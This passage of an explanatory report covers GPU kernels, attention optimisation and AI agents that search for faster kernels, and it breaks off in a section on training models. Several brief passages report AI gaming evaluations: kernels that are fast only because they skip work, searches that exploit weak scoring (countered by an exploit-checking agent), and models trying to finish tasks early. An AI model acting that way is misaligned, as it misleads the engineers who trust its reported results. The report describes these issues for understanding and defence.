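# AI-written GPU kernels and their effect on AI training, inference and the pace of development

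## What a GPU kernel is and what limits its speed

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation, or several fused together, in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar chip. It is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Training or running a large language model means executing a long series of these programs, which multiply matrices, normalise vectors, apply nonlinear functions and update weights. Their speed helps determine the cost of training and serving a model. A chip may use most of its arithmetic capacity or less than a thousandth of it, depending on the operation and how well the kernel is written.

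Until recently, a small group of specialists wrote and tuned nearly all GPU kernels. Language models now do this work too, so AI systems might speed up the development of their own successors. The potential gain depends first of all on the hardware.

### Inside the chip

The H100, a data-centre chip announced by NVIDIA (2022), is a convenient example because so much published kernel work runs on it. It has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each roughly a separate processor.

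A programmer writes a kernel as code for a single thread, the smallest unit of execution. Every thread runs the same code but uses its own index to work out which numbers to process. To add two arrays of a million elements, the programmer writes one addition and launches a million threads, and thread 7 adds the two elements at position 7. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads execute the same instruction together. Several warps make up a thread block. Each block runs on one SM, where its threads can exchange data and wait for one another. All the blocks in a launch form the grid.

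A GPU stores data in several kinds of memory, and the fast ones are small. Registers are closest to the arithmetic units, and each thread has its own. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* gives 65,536 32-bit registers per SM, with at most 255 for any one thread. Shared memory is the next closest, a scratchpad of 228 KB per SM that the threads of a block share. A 50 MB L2 cache serves the whole chip, and main GPU memory, 80 GB on the H100, is farthest away. The registers and shared memory of all 132 SMs add up to about 64 MB, less than a thousandth of main memory, so a kernel can keep only a small fraction of a model's data in them. MLC's *GPU Execution Model*, a chapter of an online textbook on kernel programming, calls moving data efficiently between these memories a core task of a fast kernel.

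Two kinds of unit do the arithmetic. General-purpose CUDA cores handle indices, comparisons and element-by-element math. Tensor cores perform only one operation, computing AB + C for small matrices A, B and C in a single instruction. They are often more than ten times faster than the CUDA cores, according to MLC, so a kernel that multiplies matrices has to use them to be competitive.

In a typical matrix kernel, a copy engine brings a small rectangle of each input matrix, called a tile, from main memory into shared memory. The tensor cores multiply the tiles and add the product to a running total. When the total is complete, a group of warps converts it to the output format and writes it back to main memory. A naive kernel performs these stages one after another, which leaves most of the hardware idle at any moment. A good kernel overlaps them, so that while the tensor cores work on tile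 *k*, the copy engine fetches tile *k* + 1 and other warps write out the result of tile *k* − 1.

### From a training step to kernel launches

A training step has a forward pass that computes the model's predictions, a backward pass that computes how the error changes with each weight, and an optimiser update. A researcher writes this in a few lines of Python, which the software breaks into operations such as normalisation, matrix multiplication and addition. The host processor queues one or more kernel launches for each operation. A large model with dozens of layers needs thousands of launches per step.

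By default, each kernel reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back there for the next kernel to read. Time can also be lost between kernels. NVIDIA, describing its 2026 Rubin GPU, uses the term "bubbles" for periods when one kernel has finished part of its output but the next cannot begin useful work until more of it is ready. These gaps matter a good deal when a model generates text one token at a time and each kernel is tiny, but hardly at all next to a multiplication that takes a millisecond.

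### The roofline

Any kernel has to do two things, move some bytes and perform some operations, and the slower of the two sets a floor under its running time. The roofline model turns this into a formula. In the version that Argonne National Laboratory (2025) teaches,

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last quantity, also called arithmetic intensity, is the number of arithmetic operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The formula assumes that data movement and calculation overlap perfectly, so it gives an upper bound that real kernels don't reach.

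For the H100, NVIDIA's specification sheet lists a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and 1,979 trillion operations per second in bf16, the 16-bit number format common in AI. The second figure assumes sparsity, meaning that half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, about 989 trillion, according to the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. Dividing 989 trillion by 3.35 trillion gives the turning point, roughly 295 operations per byte. A kernel above this point is compute-bound and would not benefit from more bandwidth, while one below it is memory-bound and leaves the tensor cores idle part of the time, no matter how efficient its arithmetic is.

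Multiplying two square bf16 matrices of 8,192 rows takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, about 1.1 trillion, and moves at least 403 MB to read both inputs and write the output. This is about 2,700 operations per byte. On an H100 at full speed, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the data movement 0.12, so the multiplication is compute-bound. Multiplying every number in a bf16 tensor by a constant, an elementwise operation, takes only one operation per number and moves four bytes, two read and two written. At 0.25 operations per byte, a kernel that does only this can reach at most 0.84 trillion operations per second on an H100, less than 0.1 percent of the chip's peak, however well it is written.

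A matrix multiplication can also be memory-bound. *How To Scale Your Model* (Ericsson, 2025) considers a batch of B inputs multiplied by a large weight matrix. When B is small compared with the matrix dimensions, almost all the memory traffic is weights, and the arithmetic intensity in bf16 is close to B. On an H100, the multiplication is therefore memory-bound for batches of fewer than about 295 tokens, and with a single token it uses the chip about as poorly as elementwise work does.

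### Tiling, fusion and number formats

Under the roofline model, an author can legitimately speed up a kernel by moving fewer bytes, using a lower-precision number format, or getting closer to the model's performance limit.

Tiling reduces main-memory traffic in a matrix multiplication. If each output entry fetched its own row of A and column of B from main memory, every pair of numbers fetched, four bytes in bf16, would feed one multiplication and one addition. The intensity would be 0.5 operations per byte instead of the 2,700 above. If a thread block instead computes a square of T × T outputs, it loads each piece of A and B into shared memory once and reuses it T times, which raises the intensity to T/2, or 64 operations per byte for T = 128. Larger tiles raise it further, but shared memory and registers limit their size. The L2 cache provides much of the remaining reduction in traffic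 because neighbouring blocks need many of the same rows and columns.

Fusion cuts the memory traffic between operations. For example, three separate elementwise kernels might scale a 1 GB tensor, add a constant and apply a nonlinear function. Each kernel reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, so together they move 6 GB, which takes 1.8 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. A fused kernel reads each number once, carries out all three steps while the number is in a register, and writes the result once. It moves 2 GB in 0.6 milliseconds, a third of the time for the same arithmetic. Fusion is harder when a step needs many values before it can produce any output, as with a sum or a maximum over a long row, and it stops helping once the combined kernel needs more registers than are available.

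Lower-precision numbers take fewer bytes, and the tensor cores process them faster. The traditional format, FP32, uses 32 bits per number: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the range, and 23 for the mantissa, which sets the precision. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to 7. FP16, also 16 bits long, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so it is more precise than BF16 but overflows sooner. The H100 added two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, added NVFP4, in which small groups of 4-bit numbers share a scale factor.

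TF32 can make benchmarks misleading. A program stores its numbers as ordinary 32-bit values, but the tensor cores use only 10 of the 23 mantissa bits when they multiply. An H100 can do about 495 trillion TF32 operations per second without sparsity, compared with 67 trillion for full FP32 on the CUDA cores. A TF32 kernel can therefore look seven times faster than a strict FP32 baseline only because its arithmetic is less precise.

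Newer chips move the turning point, but not always in the same direction. The B200 and Rubin figures below come from vendor specifications compared in Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026). Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, and each turning point is the chip's speed divided by its memory bandwidth.

| Chip | bf16 speed | FP8 speed | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Turning point, bf16 | Turning point, FP8 |
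|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 22 | 182 | 795 |

On Rubin, the B200's successor, a bf16 operation becomes compute-bound at fewer operations per byte of memory traffic than on the B200, while an FP8 operation needs more. A kernel that balanced compute and memory bandwidth well on the B200 is therefore no longer balanced on Rubin.

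### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a language model in which each token gathers information from the others, and its kernels are the best example of expert work on this problem. Each token has three short vectors, called its query, key and value, which are stacked across tokens into the matrices Q, K and V. Attention first computes a table of scores, S = QKᵀ (with a scaling factor). It then applies softmax to each row, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the row's total, and multiplies the resulting matrix by V.

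The table is the problem because it has one entry for every pair of tokens. At 32,768 tokens, that is about 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 GB in bf16, for each of a model's many attention heads. Separate kernels write the table to memory, read it for the softmax, write the result and read it again. For each head, this moves 8.6 GB and takes 2.6 milliseconds on an H100, while the arithmetic takes 0.56 milliseconds at a head dimension of 128. The queries, keys, values and output total only 34 MB.

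FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never writes the table to main memory. It fuses the whole operation and works through the keys in blocks. The obstacle is softmax, which seems to need the complete row: for numerical safety, programs subtract the row's largest score before exponentiating, and that score may turn up in the last block. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far *m*, the sum of exponentials *ℓ*, and the unnormalised output *O*. When a new block arrives with scores *s* and values *v*, the kernel computes

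m′ = max(m, largest s)
ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)
O′ = e^(m − m′) · O + Σ e^(s − m′) · v

and divides O by ℓ at the very end. The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals whenever a larger score appears. Apart from rounding, the result is exactly that of ordinary attention.

Later versions kept this idea and adapted it to the hardware, as *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes. FlashAttention-2 (2023) also split the work along the sequence, which kept more SMs busy. FlashAttention-3 (2024) used the H100's ability to copy data and multiply matrices in the background, gave different warps different jobs, and added FP8. FlashAttention-4 is designed for Blackwell, where tensor cores became twice as fast per SM but most other components did not.

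That version is based on a roofline analysis of a single SM. For a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, the two matrix multiplications take 1,024 clock cycles on a B200. The tile also needs 16,384 exponentials, which take another 1,024 cycles because the special unit that computes them handles 16 per cycle. On the H100 the same multiplications took 2,048 cycles, long enough for the exponentials to run alongside them. Zadouri and colleagues therefore send 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. A cubic has a relative error of up to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times that of the special unit, but rounding the result to bf16 adds a much larger error of about 3.9 × 10⁻³ either way. They also correct old totals only when the maximum has risen enough to change them by a factor of more than 256, since the final division gives the right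 result with or without the correction.

In the backward pass, the bottleneck is shared-memory traffic, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 pairs up thread blocks so that each loads only half of one operand, which reduces the traffic to 2,688 cycles. The kernel reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, 71 percent of the peak. At best, it runs 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and 2.7 times as fast as an implementation in the higher-level language Triton.

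The FlashAttention kernels for NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips came out more than a year after the chips were announced. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024. Blackwell was announced in March 2024. Dao writes in *FlashAttention-4*, a blog post that accompanies the March 2026 paper, that the code was first released eight months before the paper, which was about sixteen months after the Blackwell announcement. Customers had a shorter wait, because they get chips some time after the announcement. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell because NVIDIA had replaced the H100's matrix instruction with one that keeps its results in a different memory. Blackwell users still had a fast alternative, since cuDNN supported attention on the chip early. Dao adds that cuDNN has since adopted many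 of the new techniques and now runs at a similar speed.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) mostly replaces the running maximum with a fixed shift, which removes the corrections in the simplest case. Over 24 test cases, its kernel is 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 by geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n ratios), although it is 1.5 percent slower in the forward pass when each token can attend only to earlier ones. *AVO* (2026), a project in which AI agents search for better attention kernels, also treats FlashAttention-4 as a highly optimised design to improve on.

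Rubin has already shifted the hardware limits again, because NVIDIA doubled Blackwell's rate for FP32 exponentials and quadrupled it for 16-bit ones. For plain matrix multiplication, Together AI's Blackwell kernels ran on Rubin unchanged, but reached only 42 percent of the roofline in NVFP4 and 44 percent in FP8. Within days, the company's engineers raised the NVFP4 kernel to 22,000 trillion operations per second, about 64 percent of the peak, mainly by using larger tiles and deeper queues of waiting data. Porting matrix multiplication to a chip with a familiar programming model evidently takes much less work than redesigning attention for a new one.

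### From PyTorch to machine code

Programmers can write GPU code at several levels of abstraction. Lower levels give more control but require more code. Most AI researchers work at the highest level, in PyTorch, a Python library in which a matrix multiplication takes one line. For common operations, PyTorch calls a prewritten kernel, often from a vendor library such as cuBLAS (matrix algebra) or cuDNN (neural-network operations), which NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for each chip.

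torch.compile takes a researcher's PyTorch program, records its operations as a graph, derives the backward pass and generates new kernels, fusing neighbouring operations where it can. It usually writes these kernels in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes what happens to a whole tile and the compiler works out the threads and shared memory. CUDA C++ leaves both to the programmer. Both languages compile to PTX, an assembly-like language that NVIDIA keeps fairly stable from one generation to the next, and a final compiler turns PTX into machine code for a particular chip. FlashAttention-4 is written in a newer language, CuTe-DSL, which offers CUDA-level control from within Python, and uses PTX for the occasional instruction that CuTe-DSL did not yet expose. Its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, which saves a lot of time when a person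 or an AI wants to try hundreds of variants.

Kernels written with higher-level tools run slower, and the gap has grown lately. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for custom forms of attention, once reached about 80 percent of FlashAttention-3's speed on H100-class chips. By the time of PyTorch's post, the figure had fallen to 60 percent, although both had improved. The gap widened so much on Blackwell that the PyTorch team gave FlexAttention a second engine built on FlashAttention-4, which made standard forward passes 1.6 to 3.2 times faster than the Triton engine did. Triton itself may not be the cause, since Stashuk and colleagues wrote their record kernel in TLX, an extension that gives Triton programmers low-level control.

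The slower Triton kernel in PyTorch's comparison had every automatic tuning option turned up to the maximum, which shows the limits of the older kind of automation fairly well. An auto-tuner starts from a template written by a person, with a few open parameters such as tile size, number of warps, or how many tiles to queue in advance. It compiles the combinations, times them and keeps the fastest. This helps because the best setting is hard to predict. Together AI's FP8 kernel on Rubin, for example, ran at 10,895 trillion operations per second with a queue depth of four stages, 11,995 with five and 11,288 with six. But no setting of such parameters turns ordinary softmax into the running version, or moves a fifth of the exponentials to another part of the chip, unless someone has put that option into the template. Compilers do restructure programs, but only in ways allowed by rules designed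 to preserve the program's meaning.

A language model writes the source code itself, so it can change the parameters, the data layout or the algorithm, at any level from Triton down to PTX, without anyone listing the possibilities beforehand. But nothing in the procedure guarantees a correct program. An auto-tuner working from a sound template rarely produces a wrong answer, whereas a model can easily write a kernel that is fast because it skips part of the work.

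### Model FLOPs utilisation

The 71 percent that FlashAttention-4 reaches describes one kernel on one chip. For a whole training run the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU): the arithmetic the run needs per second, divided by the theoretical peak of all its chips. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation.) For a standard language model, in which every token passes through all the weights, training takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward, leaving aside the attention scores. This gives

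MFU ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

Suppose 1,024 H100s train a model of 70 billion weights at one million tokens per second. The run needs 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the chips could in theory deliver 1.01 × 10¹⁸, so the MFU is 41 percent.

The numerator of MFU counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. FlashAttention's backward pass, for example, recomputes the scores instead of storing them, and MFU doesn't count that extra multiplication, even though the tensor cores perform it. MFU also falls when chips spend time on elementwise kernels, on waiting for data from other chips or on gaps between launches. A low MFU therefore doesn't prove that the kernels are bad. An elementwise kernel that moves data at the full 3.35 TB per second is as fast as the hardware permits, but MFU is close to zero while it runs.

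## How language models search for faster kernels

Kernels are unusually good targets for automated search. The code is short. *Astra* (2025), which presents a team of AI agents that optimize kernels, starts from three production kernels of 99 to 124 lines each. An existing implementation, often a few lines of PyTorch, supplies the correct output for any input. A program can also measure a kernel's running time within seconds, so it can rank thousands of candidates without human judgement.

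Astra's formal statement of the problem is typical. Take a baseline kernel S, a candidate S′ and test inputs x₁ to xₘ. The candidate passes if

d(S′(xᵢ), S(xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i

where d measures the difference between two outputs and ε leaves room for rounding. Among the candidates that pass, the best one has the highest geometric mean speedup over the same inputs. The list of inputs is finite, so a kernel that passes can still be wrong elsewhere.

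### Propose, compile, test, time, profile, revise

A model writes a kernel, a compiler translates it, a test compares its output with the reference, and a timer measures its speed. In many systems a profiler also records what the hardware did. The code that runs these steps, called the harness, adds the results to the next prompt, and the model revises the kernel. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this loop as the field's initial approach. Later systems added evolution, memory, profiling and multiple agents.

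A compiler error identifies the faulty line, and the model can often fix it right away. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) sends compiler errors and crashes back to the model for a limited number of repairs before the harness compares any numerical outputs. A wrong output shows that the kernel has a bug but not where it is. Running time shows whether a change helped but gives little idea of what to try next, because a kernel that waits for memory and one that leaves half the chip idle may both take two milliseconds.

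Profiling can distinguish those two kernels. In one diagnosis from PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a kernel used 70 percent of the memory bandwidth and 45 percent of the arithmetic capacity. Waiting for memory accounted for 38 percent of the stalls, and only 30 percent of the warps that the chip can hold were active, so the chip often had nothing else to run while it waited for data. KernelAgent therefore recommended using fewer registers per thread, to make room for more warps, and loading more data in advance.

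*KERNELBLASTER* (Dong, Modi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much profiling details matter, using KernelBench, a set of PyTorch programs that a model must rewrite as fast kernels. On tasks that combine several operations, the system achieved a 1.57× speedup over PyTorch with full profiles and 1.22× when it saw only the number of clock cycles.

### Evolutionary search

A loop that always revises its latest kernel can spend its whole budget on a poor design. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, give the cycle that follows:

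1. The program database supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration.
2. The prompt sampler combines them with their scores, instructions and any background material.
3. A language model replies with an edit, written as pieces of old code and their replacements.
4. The harness applies the edit, and the evaluators run and score the new program.
5. The database stores the program with its scores.

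AlphaEvolve runs many of these cycles at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many quick proposals, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. The prompt sampler varies its wording at random, and the models also write instructions, which evolve in a separate database. To save computing time, the evaluators start with small, easy tests and move on to harder ones only if the results are promising. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of model samples per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. It can therefore spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single candidate.

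The database has to balance good programs against varied ones. If it always supplied the current best as the parent, the population would soon consist of near copies. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods for maintaining variety, islands and MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document retrieval, describes a version of both. It divides the population into islands that evolve separately, each with a grid whose axes are code length and difference from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program beats the one already there, so an unusual program can survive even if its score is mediocre overall. From time to time, the best programs on each island migrate to neighbouring islands.

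Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up two kernels. For a matrix multiplication kernel on its TPU chips, the system evolved only the function that picks tile sizes, which cannot change the mathematical result. Google's engineers collected input shapes from real users, used half in the search and kept the other half for the final test. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new function than with the one experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent as a result. The second task was riskier because AlphaEvolve directly edited the compiler's intermediate code for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs. It made that kernel 32 percent faster. Tests on random inputs caught errors during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input.

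The white paper reports that engineering time on the TPU kernel fell from "several months" to days, whereas Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a reduction from weeks of expert effort to days. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the evolution, the context in the prompts or the larger model, but they ran those comparisons on mathematical problems, not kernels. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial version that provides the models, database and prompt sampler, but the customer still has to write the evaluator. This is demanding because the search will exploit any weakness in the scoring. The pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to check each candidate for such exploits before adding it to the database.

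Kernel Forge preserves variety with a tree. Every valid kernel becomes a node, including those slower than their parents, because a rewrite often costs speed before later changes make it pay off. When the search moves down the tree, it picks the child with the lowest value of

L − C · √(log N_parent / N_child)

where L is the fastest time found anywhere in that child's branch, the two N's count visits, and C is a constant. The subtracted term is large for a branch that the search has seldom visited, so a slow but unexplored design gets a turn.

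### Dividing the work among agents

Astra splits the optimization loop among four agents, all running OpenAI's o4-mini. One writes and runs tests, one measures speed, one plans changes and one writes the code. Astra was tested on three kernels from SGLang, a widely used framework for serving language models. After five rounds on H100s, the optimized kernels ran 1.32 times as fast as the originals by geometric mean, compared with 1.08 times for kernels optimized by a single agent that did all four jobs.

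| SGLang kernel | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two partial attention results | 0.73× | 1.26× |
| Addition and normalisation | 1.18× | 1.25× |
| Nonlinear function and multiplication | 1.48× | 1.46× |
| Geometric mean | 1.08× | 1.32× |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the attention kernel, where the single agent wrote unrepresentative test inputs. These made its timings misleading, and it ended up with a slower kernel than it started with. On the other two kernels, the geometric means are nearly the same, at 1.32× and 1.35×. The experiment is therefore better evidence for careful test inputs than for teams of agents, and it covers only three kernels.

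The agents made changes that an experienced programmer would recognise. The attention kernel now computes two exponentials and a division once per output vector, before the loop, instead of repeating them for every element. The normalisation kernel now adds up partial sums by passing them between the registers of a warp, with only a short final step in shared memory. The third kernel loads two 16-bit numbers at a time and replaces a division with a reciprocal and a multiplication. The gains depend on the size of the input, and for the attention kernel they ranged from no speedup to 1.57×. People had to extract the kernels from SGLang and put the new versions back by hand.

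KernelAgent divides the work more finely and relies on the profiler. One agent collects the hardware counters, another identifies the bottleneck, and a third recommends fixes suited to the GPU. An orchestrator combines the recommendations with the record of earlier attempts. In a typical set-up, the system keeps the two fastest kernels and tries two fixes on each, with four workers in parallel. After each round, a model records whether the diagnosis was right and whether the fix worked. In one case, combining larger tiles with a deeper pipeline had slowed a kernel from 1.09 to 1.50 milliseconds, and the model listed that combination as one to avoid.

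On the 100 single-operation tasks of KernelBench, KernelAgent's kernels were 1.56 times as fast overall as those of torch.compile in its default mode, and they were faster on 65 of the tasks. They were also 2.02 times as fast as the kernels from an earlier version of the system, which was designed only to produce correct output.

### One kernel, round by round

PyTorch's post describes how KernelAgent, running Claude Opus 4.5, works on a kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector on an H100. The matrix has 2,048 rows and 1,048,576 columns in bf16, or 4.3 GB of data, and the kernel uses each number in it only once. Reading the matrix at full memory bandwidth takes 1.28 milliseconds, so no kernel can be faster than that.

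| Version | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Starting kernel, with 128 rows per thread block | 9.52 |
| Four rows per block, each with its own running total | 6.80 |
| Parts of the vector cached in shared memory | 6.20 |
| 32 rows per block, loaded as wide tiles, without pipelining | 4.03 |
| One row per block | 1.95 |

The starting kernel held so many running totals in registers that few warps fitted on each SM, and the chip could not request data fast enough. Cutting the number of rows eased this. Caching the vector helped only a little, since the vector takes up 2 MB and the matrix more than 4 GB. The next version went back to loading several rows together, which made memory accesses more efficient, but used small enough tiles to keep the register count down. However, with 32 rows per block, the launch had only 64 blocks for 132 SMs, so more than half of the SMs were idle. Switching to one row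 per block gave 2,048 blocks, and about 95 percent of the warps were then active.

The final kernel is 4.9 times as fast as the first, but only 7 percent faster than the one torch.compile generates, which takes 2.09 milliseconds. The final kernel still leaves about a third of the available bandwidth unused.

The same model also ran for eight rounds without a profiler, revising one kernel in sequence. Its fastest kernel took 3.20 milliseconds, because the model kept enlarging blocks and never abandoned the starting kernel's layout. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the profiler, since KernelAgent also had four workers and a shared record of past attempts.

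### What a memory of past optimisations adds

Most searches start from nothing with each new kernel, but KernelBlaster, a system by Dong and colleagues, carries a knowledge base from one kernel to the next. Each entry links a performance state, such as being memory-bound for a particular reason, to optimisations that might help and the expected gain from each. The system profiles a new kernel, looks up its state, and picks optimisations at random, favouring those with higher expected gains. It then measures the result, and a language model generates an explanation for any gap between the expected and actual gain and corrects the entry. The model's weights never change, and the knowledge base is about 50 KB of text.

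An agent with full profiles but no such memory produced kernels that were 1.67 times slower. A simpler agent, which just took the code and its profile and returned new code, used 2.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). KernelBlaster's kernel was faster than the simpler agent's in 71 percent of cases. Part of the memory's value lies in the order of changes. Adding shared-memory tiling before switching to tensor cores gave a median speedup of about 2.41×, while more than half of the repeated attempts to increase instruction-level parallelism gained less than 1 percent. A knowledge base built on one GPU model also served as a starting point for others. Meta's KernelEvolve, a system for several kinds of chip, also draws on a store of hardware knowledge.

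*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a system that records failed approaches and useful discoveries so that the model does not repeat mistakes or keep returning to the same ideas. Over 42 KernelBench tasks, the record made no statistically detectable difference to the final speedup, although the search tended to reach it sooner. A likely reason is that the record lasts for only one run. It reduces repetition, whereas KernelBlaster's memory adds lessons from other kernels that the current search might never reach.

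### Runs that last for days or weeks

*Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment by the software company Cursor and NVIDIA. A planner agent assigned 235 problems to worker agents and redistributed the work as results came in. A single text file held all the coordination rules. NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench supplied the problems, which came from more than 124 open-source models. The agents worked for three weeks on 27 Blackwell GPUs without human intervention. They wrote solutions in CUDA with PTX in one run and in CuTe-DSL in another. CuTe-DSL is rare in training data, so the agents had to rely on its documentation.

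The kernels were 1.38 times as fast, by geometric mean, as the baseline, which was PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. The figure therefore compares a large AI effort with a small one. The system beat the baseline on 149 problems and more than doubled its speed on 45 of them. The median score was only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is the baseline and 1 is the hardware limit.

Results varied a lot between kernels. An attention kernel for reading prompts outperformed the one in FlashInfer, a human-tuned library, by 84 percent. In a kernel that converts results to 4-bit numbers, the agents replaced scaling and rounding with a table of thresholds, which works because the format has 16 possible values. For ordinary matrix multiplication, the system's kernel reached 86 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS, but it was up to 9 percent faster than cuBLAS on the small batches typical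 of text generation.

In NVIDIA's *AVO*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a week on one attention kernel for the B200. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. Progress came in sudden jumps separated by long plateaus. The largest gain that the paper isolates came in version 20. Earlier versions checked at every step whether the softmax totals needed correcting, which made the threads of a warp wait for one another. Version 20 always applied a correction factor and set it to 1 when no correction was needed. This gained 8.1 percent in attention without masking, but only 1.6 percent when each token can attend only to earlier ones. Version 33 moved a few registers from the softmax warps to the other groups, which gained another 2.1 percent without masking.

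AVO also outperformed the evolutionary systems K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve when each had equal time on one H100. After about 11 hours per task, its kernels were roughly 31 percent faster than those of K-Search, the best of the three. AVO's agent chooses when to read documentation, test an idea or return to an old version, whereas the other systems fix the order of these steps in advance.

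### The cost of a search

If Cursor's 27 GPUs ran around the clock for three weeks, they used about 13,600 GPU-hours, or 58 per problem. AVO let eight searches exchange kernels every four hours, using up to 256 GPU-hours per kernel. The resulting kernels were 4 to 13 percent faster than the best from eight separate searches.

*KernelGenBench* (2026) found that specialised kernel agents used an average of 4.99 million tokens per successful kernel, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, used 1.45 to 3.33 million. The specialised agents used more partly because they kept optimising after the kernel worked. One of them used 904 million tokens in total, and versions of another ran for up to 105 hours. Brodsky and colleagues give the price of Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, five million tokens would cost between $25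 and $125, which is little compared with the cost of weeks of an expert's time.

The bottleneck depends on the type of search. *SpecGen* (2026) ran two reasoning models for 100 iterations on each of ten kernels, with GPUs reserved for each kernel, and found that the models spent most of the time generating text. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) treats GPU measurements as the scarce resource, and cites a search that ran 25,600 evaluations on H100s for a single kernel. It proposes having a language model predict which candidates are worth measuring. Cursor's experiment was closer to the second case, because hundreds of problems and agents shared 27 GPUs.

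### When more iteration stops helping

Returns diminished early in several systems. KernelAgent made a large part of its gains in the first round. On a typical kernel, KernelBlaster gained little from going beyond eight parallel attempts or four successive optimisations, although the most promising kernels continued to improve for up to eight successive optimisations.

Kernel Forge's costs rose sharply between 20 and 50 iterations, often with little gain in speed. In the language model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, one type of matrix multiplication took 94 percent of the time the researchers tracked, and after 50 iterations the generated kernel still ran at only 0.62× the speed of PyTorch's. The search did speed up softmax by 1.54×, but softmax accounted for only 0.19 percent of the time. Brodsky and colleagues conclude that a search should divide its budget among operations according to each one's share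 of running time and the strength of its existing kernel.

A search can also get stuck while better kernels remain to be found. KernelGenBench compared independent attempts with a fixed loop in which the model revises its code after each error. On kernels from the serving framework vLLM, the loop solved 24 percent and the independent attempts 28 percent. Among tasks where both failed, successive versions from the loop were 88 percent similar, compared with 36 percent for independent attempts, which suggests that the model was patching one bad design. *LLM4LLM* (2026) deals with this by restarting from the original task with a summary of the findings so far. AVO uses a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Without it, the kernels found for two tasks after 24 hours of search took 1.88 and 1.48 times as long to run. Removing AVO's library of documentation and example code had a much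 smaller effect, 2 percent on one task and 14 percent on the other.

Newer models benefit from much longer time budgets. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 25 AI infrastructure tasks, with 12 hours for each individual kernel or data transfer and 24 for larger components and systems. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (unrelated to the Astra system) led after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by the halfway point. The models sometimes tried to finish early, and the harness then prompted them to continue. In 51 runs, a new best score came after at least a quarter of the budget had passed without progress, but in 22 of those the improvement was 1 percent or less.

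## Training models to write kernels

Most of these search systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. In training, the model writes many kernels, a harness scores them, and each update adjusts the weights to make kernels like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

### Few examples to learn from

General models were weak at writing kernels at first. In *KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, they beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks on average. One reason is that they had seen little relevant code. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues report in *Kevin* (2025) that CUDA makes up less than 0.01 percent of the Stack, a large public collection of source code for training models. Commissioning more examples is expensive because few programmers can write fast kernels. The public code also omits much of what a learner needs. Yu and colleagues point out that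 repositories mostly contain finished kernels, without the slower versions and measurements that led to them.

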